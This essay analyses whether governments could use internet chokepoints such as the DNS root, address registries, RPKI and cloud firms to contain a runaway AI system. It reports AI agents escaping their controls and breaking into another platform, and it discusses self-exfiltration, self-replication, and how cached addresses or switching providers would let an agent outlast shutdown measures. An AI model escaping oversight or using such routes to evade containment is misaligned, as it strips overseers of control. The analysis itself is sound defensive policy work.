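# State control of internet infrastructure as an emergency measure against AI incidents

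## How the internet is run, and what an emergency measure would have to do

The internet joins more than 70,000 separate networks run by telephone companies, cloud firms, universities, governments and others. No single body operates the whole. The networks work together because their operators follow the same technical standards and rely on the same lists of names and numbers. A much smaller set of organisations keeps those lists, owns the long-distance cables and rents out the largest computing sites. Each has offices, machines and staff in at least one country, and so answers to at least one government. A chokepoint is a part of the network that many other parts depend on and cannot quickly replace.

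Governments have used internet chokepoints against criminals, rival states and sometimes their own citizens. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether governments could also use them in an emergency where an AI system does harm across many networks and its developer cannot stop it.

### One request, from a user to a model

Suppose someone in Nairobi uses a phone to send a question to an AI assistant whose American developer rents machines in Ireland. The phone has the assistant's name, such as assistant.example, but networks deliver data to numerical addresses. The domain name system (DNS) is the distributed directory that turns names into addresses. In the internet's early years, one office kept every name in a single file, which all connected machines copied. *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1987) describes the system that replaced this file. It consists of a tree of names split into zones,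 servers that hold the authoritative records for each zone, and programs called resolvers that fetch answers for users.

The user's internet provider usually runs the resolver, though many people use one from Google or Cloudflare. If the resolver has no stored answer, it starts at the root zone, the file that lists who runs each ending such as .com or .ru. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, manages that file. The root servers refer the resolver to a registry, the organisation that keeps the authoritative list of names under one ending. The registry's servers refer it to the domain owner's servers, which return the address.

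The resolver then keeps a copy for a period set by the record's source. Mockapetris deliberately put access to information ahead of instant updates, so a machine that cannot get a fresh copy ordinarily keeps using the old one. The directory therefore survives failures well, but a deletion takes effect gradually, as the copies expire.

Five regional registries, all membership organisations, hand out blocks of addresses to networks, which assign them to machines. An address does not reliably identify who is using it. The same machine can host dozens of unrelated websites along with mail and other services, as RIPE Labs explains, and hosting companies pass old addresses on to new customers.

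Once the phone has the address, it sends its question to the provider's network. That network is an autonomous system, which means that a single operator runs it and decides its routing. Neighbouring autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and each operator sets rules for choosing among the announcements. No central body sets the routes. An operator can cut off another network by ignoring its announcements, but the traffic may still get through via a third network.

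Many networks connect and pass traffic to one another at facilities called internet exchange points. Associations of network operators run many of these, and commercial companies run others. The question then leaves Kenya by undersea cable. Groups of telecom companies own most of the older cables, and Google, Meta and other large technology firms have paid for many of the newer ones.

Before the phone sends anything private, the server presents a certificate, a signed electronic document that ties a cryptographic key to the name. Companies and non-profits known as certificate authorities issue these. The makers of browsers and operating systems, chiefly Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, decide which authorities their software will accept. If the server has no valid certificate, an ordinary user sees a warning and probably gives up, but a program whose author left out the check connects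 anyway.

The server that answers first may belong to a content delivery network, a firm such as Cloudflare or Akamai that handles traffic for many sites from machines close to their users. The model itself runs on a cloud machine behind that server, usually one that Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns and rents out. The model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, with software to run it on specialised chips. The developer controls the model as long as the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer.

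An AI agent, a model equipped to carry out tasks with software tools, looks up names, opens connections and sends data across cables much as the user in Nairobi does. Someone might therefore interrupt it at any point on the path, though some points would be much more effective than others. An agent that already has an address needs no name lookup. A copy already running on a machine needs only chips and electricity to keep running, but it needs the network to act anywhere else.

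### Who can give the order, and who carries it out

Jurisdiction here means a state's legal power over an operator. A state can have it because the operator is incorporated there, has equipment there, employs staff who live there, or uses suppliers that the state can forbid to serve it. Even the Nairobi request falls under several states' jurisdiction at once. The United States can give orders to the developer because it is an American company. Ireland can send officials to the building that houses the machines. Kenya can order the local provider to block Kenyans' access to the assistant, but that would not affect the model. A government with power over chipmakers could also hamper a foreign cloud firm that has no office in its territory.

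A state can have such a power and still fail to get the result it wants, as Italy found with its Piracy Shield system. Under a 2023 law, owners of sports broadcasting rights can report illegal streams through an online platform, and internet providers must block the reported domain names and IP addresses within 30 minutes. In October 2024 Italy extended this duty to DNS resolvers and virtual private networks wherever they are based, but Cloudflare, an American company, refused to register.

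The Italian communications regulator, AGCOM, issued its order on 18 February 2025 and notified Cloudflare of a fine of more than €14 million on 8 January 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. In *Standing up for the open Internet*, Nemeroff and Terrell argued for the company that Italian law caps such a fine at 2% of revenue in the country, about €140,000, and that AGCOM had wrongly used worldwide revenue. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, threatened to remove the company's servers from Italy, TechRadar reported in *Cloudflare CEO threatens to pull servers from Italy after AGCOM's €14M fine*. An administrative court in Rome upheld the fine on 17 July 2026, seventeen months after the order, and Cloudflare announced a further appeal the next day, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor in *Piracy Shield*.

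A firm would probably behave differently if the order concerned a dangerous AI system and its own network were at risk. Copyright disputes give companies strong reasons to litigate. Still, Italy, a large market and EU member, could not make one foreign operator comply within a year and a half. Operators also bargain over how they comply. French courts told Cloudflare to block pirate motor-racing streams "by any effective means", and the company did so in its content delivery network but not in its public resolver. A Paris court accepted this in October 2026 and refused the broadcaster Canal+ the penalties it sought, as Van der Sar reported in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France*.

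Willing operators also need the means to comply. Italian internet providers could meet a 30-minute deadline only because each had already built software to collect the orders and apply them. If a government sent its first such order during a crisis, operators would have no such software in place.

### Loss of control and three types of incident

Many discussions of AI emergencies use the phrase "loss of control", but its meaning varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases where at least one general-purpose AI system operates "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be enormously costly or impossible. It focuses on active loss of control, where a system undermines the people overseeing it, rather than passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Cutting a cable might conceivably help with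 active loss of control, but it is hard to see how it would help with the passive kind.

By that definition, many serious incidents are not loss of control, because someone can end them without unacceptable losses. A government would want to act while that is still possible. Its useful options depend mainly on where the AI system is running and what it can access, and these two factors divide incidents into three types.

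In a single-provider incident, the system runs only on machines that its developer or one cloud firm controls. For example, an agent might start tampering with its developer's code inside the developer's data centre. The developer can act alone in such a case. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, described the emergency brake that OpenAI adopted in 2026. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous, and the staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping a large system is still harder than pulling a plug because it runs across many machines, but a state that wanted to intervene would need to reach only one company.

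In a multi-firm incident, the AI system still runs on known machines but acts inside several firms' systems. For example, an agent on one company's servers might use stolen passwords to enter a bank, a software supplier and a hospital. The agent can still be stopped at its source, but the victims may notice first without knowing where the source is, and someone has to change every password and look for whatever the agent left behind. Something close to this happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

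In a dispersed incident, copies of an AI model run on machines in several countries, such as hijacked office computers and servers rented under false names. No company can switch them all off, and no government has a list of where they are. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model had copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. In June Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, reported on a research prototype that learns as it spreads. By the end of October Anthropic was warning that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, though Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, thought the threat less novel than it sounds.

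An incident can also change type as it unfolds. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a capable system has escaped its operators but has no backup copies elsewhere and still depends on machines that people can identify. An order that would end the incident during this window may achieve little once copies have spread.

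### Four tests of a measure

Four criteria let us compare measures as different as deleting a domain name and closing a data centre. Reach is how much of the target the measure affects. Speed is how soon it takes effect after the decision, including the time operators need to carry it out. Precision is how little harm it does beyond the target. Reversibility is whether, and how completely, it can be undone.

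Piracy Shield is a good illustration because outsiders have measured its effects. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues checked a leaked list of its blocks against two public lookup tools and compared it with records of which websites used which addresses between February 2024 and June 2025.

The system is very fast, with a 30-minute deadline and no human review beforehand, but it is imprecise. The researchers confirmed that in June 2025 the blocks were still affecting 510 working websites unconnected with streaming, including those of a car mechanic and a nunnery. They consider this a lower bound. Blocks on just 131 IP addresses accounted for 508 of the sites. An earlier block on a single Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy.

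The block's reach is also doubtful. Of 6,630 blocked domain names whose history the researchers could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new IP address that was not on the list. Some of these changes were surely ordinary turnover in internet hosting, and the study has no comparison group of unblocked sites to show how many. But a streamer who wanted to avoid the block could easily do so by moving to a new address.

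Undoing the blocks proved harder than imposing them. The platform started with no procedure for lifting a block, and 98.6% of the 10,918 addresses on the list were still blocked at the end of the study. Owners leased out 453 addresses after they were blocked, and 451 of these stayed on the list, so the new users were subject to a block meant for someone else. In October 2024, a rights holder mistakenly had part of Google Drive blocked. The block was lifted within hours, but stored DNS answers kept the disruption going through the next day.

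Deleting one domain name is precise, because it harms hardly anyone except the owner, but it cannot reach an agent that connects by numerical address.

An emergency measure against an AI system may be easy to reverse technically but, unlike a block on pirate football, very hard to reverse safely. A society needs its networks back, but if copies of the system have survived, restoring the connections also restores the emergency. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes it, and warns that lifting containment before the system is neutralised returns everyone to the starting point.

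### Two answers

Control over chokepoints could support an emergency response. Gruetzemacher makes perhaps the fullest case for this, observing that an AI system needs data centres, networks and electric power, along with factories and robots if it is to act at global scale. The proposed response escalates from isolating single systems or a single facility to closing cloud regions and cutting parts of the network, and finally, if human control itself is at stake, to shutting down power. Gruetzemacher argues that network measures can be worthwhile without a total shutdown of the internet, but concedes that copies of the AI system would probably keep spreading under partial disruption.

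The framework is built on analogies with stock-market halts, reactor shutdowns and nuclear escalation, and nobody has tried it on a real incident. It also assumes that the AI system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which Gruetzemacher says planners must check. An incident confined to a single provider meets this condition almost by definition, but a dispersed one may not.

The paper sets geopolitics aside, but notes that a response across borders would need either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. The second answer starts from this problem and holds that using state control of internet infrastructure would mainly cause fragmentation, the splitting of the internet into parts that no longer share names, addresses, routes or services. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call it weaponized interdependence when states use their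 authority over network hubs to watch others or shut them out. A government targeted this way has good reason to build substitutes for the hub used against it. It may do so even if the stated purpose was to stop a runaway AI, since it can't easily confirm that claim during the crisis. Companies can withdraw too, as Cloudflare threatened to do over a fine. If the second answer is right, a state that uses a chokepoint in one AI incident will have fewer networks within its reach in the next.

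## When control of a hub gives a state power: the theory and its limits

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that the networks behind global finance and communication tend to concentrate, giving the states where they concentrate a lasting advantage. Much of the older writing on globalisation held instead that dense economic ties spread power, because no country can easily bully the rest if each depends on several others. Farrell and Newman's theory is about governments pressuring other governments, so how far it helps with a runaway AI system depends on which of its steps require the target to be a state.

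### Why networks grow hubs

Network theorists call each member of a network a node and each connection a tie. A hub is a node with far more ties than most. Farrell and Newman give several reasons why hubs form without anyone planning them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, which researchers call preferential attachment. Many services become more valuable to each user as others join. Sending everything through a few central points also costs less than building a link between every pair of members, and the firms at those points learn more about the business than their competitors do.

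An established hub is hard to displace because a rival has to persuade many users to move at about the same time. The main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a system that a New York bank was developing. Around 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that left would have had trouble finding anyone to exchange messages with.

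Farrell and Newman argue that the internet acquired several centres, although its designers wanted none. They point to the roughly 300 cables that carry 97% of intercontinental traffic, the exchange points in large cities, and the few American companies that dominate search, social media and cloud computing. They also cite an estimate that 70% of the world's web traffic goes through Amazon's machines in Northern Virginia. That estimate deserves little weight, because the magazine headline behind it gives the figure for a whole county rather than for Amazon.

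### Two conditions and two effects

A state can use a hub only if it has jurisdiction over it. The state also needs domestic institutions that can exploit this jurisdiction, which means laws that permit the action and an agency able to carry it out. Opposition at home must not be strong enough to prevent the action. If several states have jurisdiction over a hub, they may have to act together.

A state that meets both conditions can watch what passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch all the inmates. The state can also restrict or punish others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

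The United States has used SWIFT in both ways. In the 1990s SWIFT resisted official requests for its data. But after 11 September 2001 the US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena the data, and SWIFT found this hard to refuse because it kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. In 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT, and the European Union banned SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. SWIFT then disconnected those banks. Farrell and Newman doubt that either the United States or the EU could easily have managed this alone. The United States had the sanctions office and the legal powers, but SWIFT's headquarters were in Europe.

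Pelc (2023), reviewing Farrell and Newman's later book in *Weaponized Plumbing*, sees a good deal of ordinary diplomacy in this story. SWIFT's founders chose Belgium to counter American financial dominance, and Washington got access to the data by agreeing to share what it learned with European governments. But in 2018 SWIFT again delisted Iranian banks under threat of American sanctions, even though the EU objected. An operator that fears one government enough may obey it without the other's consent.

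On the internet, Farrell and Newman found only the panopticon effect. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, described American surveillance there as "a home game for us." American agencies obtained records from technology companies under the PRISM programme and copied traffic at exchange points and undersea cable landing stations.

Successive US administrations declined to use the same position to cut other countries off. They believed that an open internet favoured American companies and values, and they could hardly ask other governments to leave it alone while using it as a weapon themselves. They also lacked the means to make internet companies exclude others. The United States had largely let these companies regulate themselves since the 1990s, and it had nothing like the Treasury's power over banks.

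The contrast may be slightly too simple, because informal pressure on companies can apparently achieve some of what a legal power would, at least against one small organisation. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster 2021) summarises a chapter by Natasha Tusikov about WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. Under American pressure, payment firms stopped handling its donations, it lost its domain name, and Amazon disabled its cloud storage. Institutions can also change when a new threat appears, as Farrell and Newman acknowledge, although people tend to resist new powers that they fear a government will use against them. A legislature might well grant such powers after an AI disaster, but would be unlikely to do so during one.

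### What happens to a network when a hub goes

Suppose ten networks each connect only to one hub. Any of the 45 pairs of networks can communicate in two steps through the hub, but if the hub shuts down, they all lose contact.

The ten can also form a ring, with a side link between each pair of neighbours. While the hub is running, the 10 neighbouring pairs are one step apart and the other 35 are two steps apart, so the average path is 80/45, or about 1.8 steps. If the hub shuts down, traffic goes around the ring and every pair stays connected. Ten pairs are then one step apart, ten are two, ten are three, ten are four, and five are five, which makes 125 steps for 45 pairs, or about 2.8 on average.

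However, the side links have to carry much more traffic when the hub is shut. With the hub running, each link needs to carry traffic for only the two networks it joins. Without the hub, the 125 steps fall on ten links, so each link carries traffic for an average of 12.5 pairs of networks. If the links have little spare capacity, large transfers will become very slow, while short messages will still get through. Shutting the hub might therefore delay an AI system that is trying to copy its weights, but it would do much less to stop a person or another program from sending instructions to an agent already in place.

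Real networks are messier than the example above. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated the loss of nodes in artificial networks and on maps of real ones. They used the same measure as the example, the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. In a "scale-free" network, where most nodes have very few ties and a handful have a great many, deleting a random 5% of the nodes did not lengthen this average, but deleting the most connected 5% doubled it.

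They then tested a map of the internet with 6,209 autonomous systems. Deleting a random 2.5% had no effect, but deleting the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path length, and at about 3% the network broke into fragments. Since 3% of that map is about 186 networks, a government would have had to switch off nearly all of the largest operators at once to fragment it, which would have wrecked the internet for everyone. The result therefore doesn't prove that the internet has an Achilles' heel, as is sometimes claimed.

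Doyle, Alderson and colleagues replied in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005) that the physical internet has no such hubs. They looked at routers, the machines that forward traffic. A router can handle only so much data, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, which encourages engineers to gather traffic locally and send it over a few very fast lines. As a result, the routers with the most links sit at the edge of the network, where losing one cuts off only local users. Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, was a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities.

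To show how much the wiring matters, they drew several toy networks that had the same set of ties per node and differed only in how those ties were arranged. The one that resembled Abilene could carry more than a hundred times as much traffic as the one with hubs in the middle. They then deleted the most damaging routers one by one and rerouted the traffic. Even after losing many routers, the Abilene-like network outperformed the intact hub network.

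In *Re*, a 2005 post to a network operators' mailing list, sgorman1 accepted that the scale-free model fails but had seen no refutation of the empirical work on removing hubs. sgorman1 admitted to not having read the new paper yet. The two sets of results are compatible, because Albert and colleagues mapped operators while Doyle and colleagues mapped machines.

The map of operators is more useful to a government, because its orders go to companies. A single company may own the routers on several physically separate paths, in which case spare cables that protect against a ship's anchor don't protect against an order to their owner. Doyle and colleagues also note that connections at higher layers, such as links between web pages, are not bound by the physical limits on routers. Hubs are therefore more likely among directories, platforms and cloud services than among cables. According to *Least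 Effort Strategies for Cybersecurity* (2003), a fibre network degrades quickly when its best-connected cities drop out, but more slowly if the carriers interconnect more, which helps in much the same way as the side links in the ring.

Doyle and colleagues also distinguish between two ways that parts of the internet can fail. The internet copes well with parts that "fail off", or disappear, because its protocols detect the loss and send traffic another way. It copes badly with parts that "fail on", which stay connected and abuse the mechanisms that keep the network running, as worms do. A rogue AI agent is a part that has failed on, and shutting down a hub to stop it makes other parts fail off, which is the kind of damage the internet survives best.

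### Stopping a machine and pressing a government

The case for using a hub against an AI system rests on four premises:

1. The hub is central: much of the relevant traffic or service goes through it.
2. A state can command the hub's operator, and can do so in time.
3. The AI system cannot switch to another route or supplier before the harm is done.
4. The harmful activity depends on what the hub provides.

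If all four claims are true, closing the hub to the system should end the harm. The size of a cloud firm or the number of cables landing in one country is evidence only for the claim about centrality. The ring of side links shows that a hub can be central and still easy to do without, and a model already running on a hijacked computer may not need one.

Coercion means changing a government's choices by harming it or threatening to. Denial means taking away a capability, regardless of what the target wants. Farrell and Newman considered both but were mainly concerned with coercion. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the whole phenomenon in terms of gaining "a bargaining advantage over others". An emergency measure against an AI system is almost entirely denial, because no one is negotiating with the system.

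Coercion can work even when the cutoff is incomplete. Iran kept some trade going after it lost SWIFT, partly by barter, but Pelc puts the fall in its exports at 75%, and lifting the ban became a central part of the nuclear deal three years later. Denial requires a much more complete cutoff, because if a measure stops three-quarters of the copies of a self-replicating program, the remaining quarter may replace them. Slowing the spread still helps if it gives people time to find and remove the copies, but then the removal is what ends the emergency.

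Denial is in one respect easier against a program than against a government. A government can refuse to give in and let its population suffer, whereas a program that has lost its only connection to its victims cannot harm them further. Much of the sanctions literature deals with why governments hold out, a problem that does not arise here.

The premise about switching changes most when the target is software. An Iranian bank could have sent payment messages through another system, but it was locked in because the banks it needed to reach were on SWIFT and had no reason to leave. An AI agent that needs a computer to run on does not need anyone else to move with it. It may be able to use another cloud firm or a badly protected server, and reach it by any available route. The agent is locked in only where it needs something specific, such as a scarce chip or access to a particular hospital's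 network. In the hospital case, defenders can also disconnect the hospital, since they know where it is even if they cannot locate the agent.

Farrell told the Japan Economic Foundation that in many areas Japan would find it highly inconvenient, but possible, to get certain resources elsewhere. Inconvenience may be enough for coercion, but denial requires that switching be impossible for as long as the emergency lasts. According to Drezner, networks that rely on massive fixed investment are generally less vulnerable to disruption by new technology. That would make chip factories and large data centres better points of control for denial than, say, DNS resolvers, which a program can replace with a list of addresses.

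The parts of the theory about operators apply to AI incidents with little change. Hubs form for the same reasons whoever uses them, and a state still needs both jurisdiction and working institutions. In a single-provider incident, the developer's own data centre is effectively the hub, and all four premises are likely to hold. In a dispersed incident, the ability to switch is probably the first thing to undermine the argument, and the state may not know whom to command.

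The panopticon effect may be more useful here than the chokepoint effect, though it tends to get little attention in discussions of emergency shutdowns. In an incident spread across machines that no one has listed, a state watching traffic at large hubs might be able to spot computers that contact the same unusual addresses or transfer files the size of a model's weights. This surveillance would miss copies that send little traffic, and it would capture the data of many innocent people. But it would not disrupt the network, and the United States has already shown that it can collect traffic on this scale.

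### When the machine is in someone else's country

Coercion becomes relevant again once copies run on machines abroad, because another government then has to act or let its companies act. If it refuses, a state that controls hubs might try to force it. Such attempts have a mixed record. Drezner explains that sanctions tend to work when the demand is clear, other countries join in, no third state props up the target, and the two sides do not expect to clash again. Control of a hub makes broad support less necessary and rescue by a third state less likely, but it has little effect on the other factors. Drezner concludes that such control makes states more likely to attempt coercion but does not guarantee success. He notes that American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela under the first Trump administration, though the threat of secondary sanctions did work on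 European allies.

Other contributors to the volume, which Drezner edited with Farrell and Newman, reach similar conclusions. As Stuster summarises them, Thomas Oatley finds that financial pressure was effective against terrorist organisations and helped bring Iran to negotiate, but achieved less against Russia. Bruce Jentleson objects that the theory measures a state's power without enough regard for its influence, meaning whether the target does what the state wanted. Mikhail Krutikhin describes how Russia's use of gas supplies to pressure its neighbours led Europe to look for other suppliers. Harold James warns that dominant states now risk "overuse" of their hubs.

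This suggests that in an AI emergency, pressure would work best on allies, who might well have cooperated if asked. A rival that also felt threatened by the AI system would have its own reasons to stop it, while one that suspected a pretext would see the pressure as another round of sanctions. The demand would also be hard to make clear if neither side knew how many copies of the system existed.

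The pressure could also do unintended damage. Drezner recalls that American measures threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, an outcome the administration had neither expected nor wanted. A state also cannot always restore what it has cut off. Pelc writes that after the nuclear deal the Obama administration told European banks they could deal with Iran again, but many stayed away for fear that the United States would reverse its policy, as it soon did. An order to isolate a foreign cloud firm could similarly keep customers away long after the order had lapsed.

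In their closing chapter to the volume, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, Farrell and Newman later complained that people were applying the term "weaponized interdependence" to all sorts of economic pressure. They reserve it for cases where a state exploits the networks that underlie the world economy to watch others or shut them out. A state that closes its own market is using an older kind of sanction. By that standard, a government that bans a foreign AI service from its territory is not weaponizing interdependence, but one that orders a global cloud firm to drop the service everywhere may be.

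They have changed their minds more about who holds this power. In 2019 they thought that only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China could benefit from it. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2025, they wrote that the age of weaponized interdependence truly began that June, when Washington announced a framework deal with Beijing, and that the United States was learning what it is like to be on the receiving end. If the American government shut a Chinese-run AI system out of shared networks, it would now have to expect that China could respond with chokepoints of its own.

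## Who controls names, addresses, routes and certificates

The United States could in principle remove any top-level domain, such as .com, from the internet's directory by giving orders to two organisations on its soil. ICANN is based in Los Angeles. Verisign, based in Virginia, produces the directory's master file, called the root zone file, for ICANN and also runs the .com registry.

ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016) divides the work of updating the root zone file, which lists domain endings such as .com, between ICANN and Verisign. ICANN checks that a requested change came from the organisation that runs the ending, then passes it to Verisign. Verisign edits the file, signs it cryptographically and puts it on a server, where root server operators collect it. Verisign must publish at least 99% of ordinary changes within 72 hours and all emergency changes within 6 hours,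 and it must issue a new file every 24 hours. Verisign renewed the agreement in October 2024 for eight more years.

The emergency procedure is meant to restore a failed domain ending. It covers natural disasters, cyberattacks, the appointment of a temporary registry, and any other event that both parties agree is urgent. Only the last of these could cover removing an ending during an AI crisis. ICANN's *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2024) added a category of "urgent" changes, but these are also for restoring service. The 2016 text excludes deletions of endings from its time limits. The contract was not written for hurried removals, though Verisign could surely work faster than it requires.

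Until 2016 the US Department of Commerce oversaw changes to the root. No American official now has to approve them, but ordinary American law still applies. California law governs the contract, and ICANN must seek licences from the US Treasury's sanctions office for some of the work. Verisign also needs ICANN's consent to move its system for root changes to another country.

### Editing the root and switching it off

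IANA, the part of ICANN that manages internet names and numbers, lists thirteen root server names in *Root Servers*. Twelve organisations run them, with Verisign running two. Nine of the twelve are based in the United States: Verisign, ICANN, the carrier Cogent, the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium, the universities of Southern California and Maryland, NASA, the Department of Defense and the Army. The other three are Netnod in Sweden, RIPE NCC in the Netherlands and the WIDE Project in Japan. Together, the twelve answer queries using servers at roughly 2,000 sites around the world.

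If the nine American operators stopped answering queries, the DNS root would still work, because a resolver that gets no reply from one root server tries another, and the other three operators publish the same file. Vermeer (2025) concludes in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that a shutdown would probably require control of all twelve operators and a way to push the change quickly to all their sites.

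Changing the file is much easier. Netnod's *What are root name servers?* explains that the operators publish the root zone as written and have no authority to alter it. One edit in Virginia would therefore normally reach the servers of the Swedish, Dutch and Japanese operators without anyone ordering them to publish it. They could still physically keep serving the previous day's file, whose signatures remain valid for some days, and might do so if the edit looked like an attack on another country.

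The smallest order covers a single domain name and goes to the registry that runs the name's ending. For .com, that is Verisign, an American company, wherever the name's owner lives. In 2012 American authorities went through Verisign to seize bodog.com, a gambling site's name that had been bought through a Canadian firm. Courts have also gone through registries to act against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. But the owner can buy another name within minutes, perhaps under an ending that no American company runs.

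Removing a country's domain ending would affect everyone who uses it. For .ru, that means several million names, including those of hospitals and newspapers. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove .ru, and ICANN refused. In 2016 an American appeals court refused to let victims of terrorism seize Iran's .ir, partly because of the harm to others who relied on it. ICANN's rules provide for "revocation", which its contract for managing names (ICANN, 2016) defines as taking responsibility for a country's ending away from its current manager. The ending would normally continue under a new manager.

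Removing a country's domain ending from the root file would also have the least effect inside that country, where it has the most control. Internet providers there could load a copy of the file that still listed the ending, and their customers might notice nothing.

### How long stored copies last

The longer the storage time set for root records, the longer stored copies can delay a deletion or a shutdown. Wessels (2015), in *Different TTLs in the root zone*, wrote for Verisign that the root had always used 48 hours for the records that point to each ending's servers. ICANN's *RSSAC003* (2015) found that the storage times had not changed since 1999, and noted that long ones make the system more robust to failures.

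Suppose every root server stops responding at once. A busy resolver fetches the .com record again whenever its copy expires, so when the outage begins, that copy is equally likely to be any age between 0 and 48 hours. After *t* hours, the share of such resolvers that still have a usable copy is 1 − *t*/48, which is 87.5% after 6 hours, 75% after 12, 50% after 24 and zero after 48. A resolver that rarely gets requests for a small top-level domain may have no copy of that domain's record, and would immediately fail to resolve names under it.

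Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after a day, which is somewhat faster than this. The signature checks that many resolvers run support the faster estimate, because they require a further record for each domain ending, and that record lasts only 24 hours. Resolvers that couldn't renew it might start rejecting answers, about half of them after 12 hours and nearly all after 24. But other practices would slow the failure. RFC 8767, a 2020 internet standard, lets resolvers reuse expired records when they can't reach the source, and some administrators keep their own copy of the whole root file.

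If ICANN and Verisign only stopped issuing new root zone files, the effect would take even longer, because the root servers can keep using the last file for up to a week.

Resolvers are less likely to fall back on expired copies when an ending is deleted, because the root servers still reply that the ending does not exist. If Verisign took the full six hours to publish the change, half the stored copies would be gone 30 hours after the order and the rest after 54. Restoring the ending would also take time, because resolvers store the answer that a name does not exist, in some cases for up to a day.

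A single deleted .com name usually disappears faster, because most of the world's resolvers have never looked it up. But the resolvers most likely to have it cached are those serving computers that contact the name regularly. If an AI system used a .com name to coordinate its copies, those copies could be among the last to lose it.

Numerical addresses keep working when domain names stop resolving, so an AI agent that has saved the addresses it needs can carry on, while people who have saved none gradually lose access to almost everything online. This makes blocking name resolution a very poor emergency measure, because it can harm the public far more than the agent it is meant to stop.

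### Address registries and the records behind routes

Each of the five regional address registries is subject to the courts of the country where it is based, though it has members in many others. The last column below gives the share of IPv4 routes (those using the older and still dominant type of address) that had a valid signed record in early 2026, according to Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*.

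| Registry | Seat | Main region | Valid IPv4 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIN | Virginia, United States | North America | 52.5% |
| RIPE NCC | Amsterdam, Netherlands | Europe and the Middle East | 74.1% |
| APNIC | Brisbane, Australia | Asia and the Pacific | 55.5% |
| LACNIC | Montevideo, Uruguay | Latin America | 66.6% |
| AFRINIC | Ebène, Mauritius | Africa | 56.6% |

A registry's membership database does not control traffic. In November 2011 Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC to lock the registration of four address blocks linked to a criminal operation. RIPE NCC complied, but lifted the lock two months later after deciding that the order lacked a sufficient legal basis. The lock prevented changes to the database entries but did not require any network to stop carrying traffic to those addresses.

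The signed records are different, because routers can act on them automatically. They belong to the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in which the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may announce it. Other networks download these statements and compare them with the announcements they receive. This is meant to stop one network from announcing another's addresses, by mistake or to intercept traffic.

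*On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) examines what would happen if the registries made mistakes or acted under compulsion. The effect depends on how networks classify a route. A route is valid if at least one record covers its addresses and names the right network and an acceptable block size. It is invalid if at least one record covers its addresses but none matches, and unknown if no record covers them.

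Withdrawing a record therefore usually turns a valid route into an unknown one, which networks still accept. They have little choice, because a network that rejected unknown routes would cut itself off from more than a third of IPv4 routes. In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 2.0% were invalid and 37.7% had no record, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026).

The exception is when a second record covers the same addresses. Suppose a hosting company has 4,096 addresses and a record that lists its own network. A customer announces 1,024 of them from a different network and has a separate record for those. If the customer's record disappears, the host's record still covers the addresses but lists only the host's network, so the customer's route becomes invalid. Networks that filter out invalid routes will drop it.

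An order to cut off a block of addresses would thus require the registry to do two things. It would have to remove the target's own record, because one matching record is enough to keep a route valid, and publish a contradictory record, which could name another network or state that no network may announce the block. ARIN has the technical means to do both for nearly all its participating members, because it runs the certificate authority for 8,232 of the 8,403 organisations signed up for RPKI there (Gorman 2026, *Routing Security Update*).

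An organisation that keeps its own keys is also vulnerable. Cooper and colleagues show that a registry can reissue the certificate above the organisation's own and leave out that organisation's addresses, sometimes without disturbing anyone else's records. Outsiders may find such a change hard to tell from routine maintenance. *From the Consent of the Routed*, a later paper by Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, proposes ways to make it visible.

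These powers extend across national borders. Cooper and colleagues matched address allocations to countries and found that ARIN, through a certificate for the American carrier Sprint, could affect networks in Europe and the Middle East. RIPE NCC, which is subject to Dutch law, could affect networks in Asia and the Americas. The researchers modelled a full rollout of RPKI because it then had less than 1% of the records they expected it to have eventually.

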